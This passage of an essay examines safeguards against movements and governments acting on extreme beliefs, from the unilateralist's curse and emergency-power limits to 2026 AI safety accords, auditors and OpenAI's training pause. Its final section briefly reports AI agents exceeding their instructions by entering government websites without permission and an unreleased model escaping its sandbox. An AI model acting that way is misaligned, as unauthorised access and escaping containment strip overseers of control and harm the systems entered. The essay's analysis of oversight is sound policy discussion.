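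Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run a large charitable funder of work on AI risk, had a similar worry about effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited time and money. In *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, Karnofsky (2022) argued that maximizing one goal is dangerous unless you are sure it is the right one. He thought the movement had mostly avoided trouble because of its members' good judgement and "general anti-radicalism", and that its ideas gave them too little guidance.

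Two months later the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's largest donors, and a jury later convicted him of defrauding customers of billions of dollars. Earlier in 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen had asked him about a bet with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying this one. Bankman-Fried was willing, with some caveats, to keep playing double or nothing. After ten rounds the expected number of Earths would be about 1.2, but the chance of any surviving would be about one in 840. This attitude may have had little to do with the fraud, which greed could also explain. Karnofsky later wrote that he would now make the part of his essay on avoiding the pitfalls less reassuring.

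Advice of this kind only restrains people who accept it, and Lenin would have found it contemptible. A public rule against violence does more, because other members can see when somebody breaks it. Stop AI had such a rule and enforced it against one of its founders. Radical environmentalists also largely kept to their rule against harming people over thousands of illegal acts. Even if the danger is real, a movement loses little by following the rule, since private violence would rarely prevent a catastrophe.

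Members also need to be able to object and to leave. In the standard version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, 26 of 40 volunteers went on to the highest voltage when told to give a stranger what they thought were electric shocks. When two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused to continue, only 4 of 40 went that far. But permission to leave may not be enough. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion in Poland ordered his men to shoot the Jews of Józefów, and said that older men who did not feel up to it could step out. According to the historian Christopher Browning, only about a dozen of nearly 500 stepped out at first, and the battalion killed some 1,500 people that day.

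Freedom to leave would have mattered more in Aum Shinrikyo, which murdered Shuji Taguchi because he wanted to leave and knew about an earlier death. The drawback is that people who leave take secrets with them, which at an AI company might include the details of a dangerous model.

### Predictions that can fail

A movement can also limit how long it holds a false belief. Its leaders can say what they expect to happen and by when, and what evidence would change their minds. They can then let outsiders check the results.

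Ehrlich gave dates for the famines he predicted but did not say what result would end the case for compulsion. Had India's government promised in 1976 to stop the sterilisation drive if harvests recovered and the birth rate fell faster, the World Bank's notes from that November would have been grounds for stopping. A leader can still evade such a promise, as Hon-Ming Chen did in Texas.

Scoring people's forecasts seems to improve their judgement. In a forecasting tournament that US intelligence agencies funded from 2011 to 2015, Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and their colleagues found that about an hour of training in probability made people's forecasts roughly 10% more accurate. But the questions covered only the next few months, and people can't wait to see whether a forecast of extinction was right.

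The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get around this in 2022 by having experts and people with excellent forecasting records debate such risks for months. The typical AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the typical skilled forecaster put it at about 0.4%. Both groups barely changed their estimates after the debate. The skilled forecasters also gave AI about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it about 9%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This doesn't show whether AI will kill people, but it is a reason to trust both groups less when they expect slow progress, especially the skilled forecasters.

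Outside review led the British Eugenics Society to drop Fisher's figure, but few people in China could have reviewed Song Jian's projections. If a danger is real and close, review delays the response to it. Reviewers may also be too complacent, as the skilled forecasters were about mathematics.

### Acting alone

A group of careful, well-meaning people can still do something terrible if any one of them can do it alone. Suppose each of ten laboratories could take a drastic step that would be a mistake, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it to be right. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.95^10, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance that at least one goes ahead. With *N* actors who each have a probability *p* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

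| Actors able to act alone | Each has a 1% chance of error | Each has a 5% chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so and had not, but it took only one person who thought a few rabbits could do little harm.

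Bostrom and colleagues compare acting alone with bidding in an auction where nobody knows what the prize, such as an oilfield, is worth. The bidder who most overestimates its value tends to win and then regret it, so a sensible bidder offers less than their own estimate. Someone thinking of acting alone should be cautious for the same reason. Their decision only matters if everyone else has considered the action and declined, which is evidence that they are being too optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how cautious to be in a simple case, where the action is as likely to be good as bad and each person's estimate of its value has a typical error of 1. If only one person could act, they should do so if their estimate is above zero. If two people could act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and with four people the threshold is 1.

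Few people could do this calculation in practice, so the paper also suggests simpler rules, such as holding a vote or deferring to existing laws and institutions. It sums these up as "comply in action, defy in thought". In mid-1974 a group of American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss the risks. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, produced guidelines in February 1975.

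A vote is a weaker safeguard when voters tend to make the same mistakes. People in one movement read the same essays and talk to one another, so it is less likely that only one of them is wrong and more likely that a majority is. A vote among Shoko Asahara's ministers would not have prevented Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack on the Tokyo subway. Voters should therefore include some people who don't share the movement's assumptions, and preferably some whom the action would affect.

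Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may not favour their principle of deferring to others. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. Many scientific and religious dissenters also acted against nearly everyone around them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this admission to argue against the principle. The objection is good for speech. Li Wenliang's warning about the new disease in Wuhan would have failed a vote among the local authorities, and if he had been wrong, other doctors could have said so. The case for deferring is much better when an action would hurt people irreversibly.

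In most of the historical cases, deferring to colleagues would not have helped, because one government was acting and its members agreed or were afraid to disagree. The unilateralist's curse applies better to lone attackers. If 25 million Americans fear that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, and each has a one in ten million chance of deciding to attack someone over it, the chance that at least one does so is about 92%. No movement could screen its sympathisers well enough to rule this out. One attack is therefore weak evidence about the rest, but campaigners should expect one and state their opposition to violence clearly beforehand.

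Anyone who follows the principle accepts that they will sometimes hold back when they are right and the majority is wrong. They can keep arguing their case, but this helps only if there is enough time to persuade the majority.

### Limits on emergency powers

Governments did most of the harm in the earlier cases, and no private rule would have restrained them. Constitutions are meant to restrain governments by limiting how long emergency powers last, setting how many legislators must approve them, and specifying which rights they can restrict.

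Expiry dates alone have often failed to end emergency powers. Johnson argues in *Permanent Emergency* that constitutions contain many rules about how an emergency begins and far fewer about how it ends. France declared a twelve-day emergency after the terrorist attacks of 2015, and it lasted two years. As it ended, parliament put several emergency powers into ordinary law, including the power to restrict people's movements without a warrant. Israel has renewed its state of emergency since 1948. Germany's Enabling Act of March 1933 let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, including the sterilisation law of July 1933. The act had a four-year limit, but the government renewed it.

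The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed in 2004 that emergency powers should get harder to renew each time, so that a government would have to keep persuading its opponents to extend them. The executive could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend the powers for two months, 60% for two more, and 70% for another two. After that, each extension would need 80%.

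Much depends on how one counts the votes, as two emergencies show:

| Vote | For | Against | Share of votes cast | Share of all seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Enabling Act, March 1933 | 444 | 94 | 83% | 69% |
| Indian emergency, lower house, July 1975 | 336 | 59 | 85% | About 65% |

The Indian and German governments had both locked up some of their opponents, so each cleared 80% of the votes cast. If absent members had counted as votes against, neither could have reached 70%. On Ackerman's timetable, the Indian emergency would then have lapsed around November 1975, five months before Karan Singh announced the population policy. But Indira Gandhi also had enough votes to amend the constitution, and she did so. In Germany, Nazi stormtroopers stood in the hall during the vote, and it is hard to believe that Hitler would have accepted defeat.

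India later adopted a rule somewhat like Ackerman's. Since 1978, a national emergency has needed a two-thirds vote in both houses every six months, and no government has declared one. But leaders can use other powers instead. The Israel Democracy Institute describes how Narendra Modi's government used emergency measures and a constitutional change in 2018–2019 to end the special status of Jammu and Kashmir. South Africa's constitution requires 60% of the National Assembly to renew a state of emergency after the first extension. During the pandemic, the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute, and a minister extended it month by month for two years. International IDEA's *Emergency Law Responses and the Covid-19 Pandemic* (2021) treats constitutional and statutory emergencies separately because their safeguards differ.

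Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty in force since 1976, lets states suspend some rights only when an officially proclaimed emergency "threatens the life of the nation", and only as far as the situation strictly requires. Even then, they may not suspend the right to life, the bans on torture, slavery and retroactive criminal laws, freedom of thought and religion, or everyone's right to recognition as a person before the law. That last right directly contradicts Saint-Just's doctrine that an enemy stands outside the law. The right to a fair trial is not on the list, although the UN committee that interprets the treaty has said since 2001 that states must preserve the essentials of a fair trial during an emergency. The committee cannot force a government to comply. India joined the treaty only in 1979, and China has signed but never ratified it.

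*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) found that sixty democracies studied from 1974 to 2016 were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. At that rate, a hypothetical 4% chance of decline in an ordinary year would rise to 7% in an emergency year. The first version of the paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the increase at 59%, so the exact size depends on the method of analysis. It also called emergencies a possible symptom of decline, which is a fair caution, because a leader who already wants to weaken democracy has a good reason to declare one. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively concludes that terrorism damages democracies more by enlarging the security services and embittering politics than through emergency powers. France's new permanent powers fit that account.

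Governments may also be tempted to break rules that are strict. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* identifies 115 of 853 declarations as unlawful. Declarations were more likely to be unlawful where a second chamber had to approve them, and unlawful declarations were more common under autocratic governments. So these limits work best in countries where courts and legislators can already block the government, and they would have done little to restrain Stalin.

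If a real danger lasts for years, Ackerman's rule lets a fifth of the legislature end the emergency powers that are containing it. He accepts this because the legislature can still pass ordinary laws to deal with the danger. Passing laws takes time, but the emergency powers available in the first week or two cover threats that need an immediate response.

### Auditors, a pause and the Manchester Compact

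The safeguards on AI companies are newer and mostly voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump, who called it "almost like a constitution". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation. Independent auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

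The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company has now agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The commitment on boards is even weaker, because the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says only that each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance by the end of January.

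An auditor who depends on a company for fees has a reason to please it. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in an experiment on factories in Gujarat, India, published in 2013. Normally each factory chose and paid its own pollution auditor. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The AI accord resembles the system that worked badly because it lets companies hire their own auditors. The White House could change that without slowing anyone down.

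Audits do have drawbacks if time is short. They take staff away from other safety work, and giving auditors close access to a model gives thieves one more way to reach it. The added risk of theft matters if Christiano is right that theft is the main obstacle to slowing down.

OpenAI's pause in September went further than the accord requires. The company stopped training its most advanced models after its agents had gone beyond their instructions, in some cases entering government websites without permission. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). During that time, the company also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised concerns.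 It had also paused some training in August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*).

The pause shows that a company in a race can stop, and that it will sometimes listen to its own staff. The safeguard was weak in one respect, because OpenAI both set the condition for resuming and judged whether it had met it, and an outsider cannot check whether a company is "confident". OpenAI could fix this with little effort by naming the tests beforehand and letting the new auditor confirm the results.

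An eleven-day pause did OpenAI little harm, but a six-month pause might let a less careful rival take the lead. Sam Altman had already suggested a joint pause to his staff, but Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that competitors may find it hard to agree. Agreement was easier for the microbiologists of 1974 because they had no products to sell and far less money at stake.

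In a statement of 30 November 2026, the British Prime Minister's Office proposed a "Manchester Compact" that it hopes governments will agree to during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Disclosure across borders could weaken the argument for racing, because each government would know more about what the others were doing.

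But the G20 works by consensus, so the unilateralist's curse applies in reverse. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same arithmetic holds when any one member can block something good. If each of the 21 members had a 5% chance of wrongly refusing a sound text, the chance that at least one did would be about 66%. In practice, diplomats usually avoid a refusal by weakening the text, and a G20 declaration is not binding. The negotiations will probably take most of 2027, a third of the time Christiano thinks may be left.
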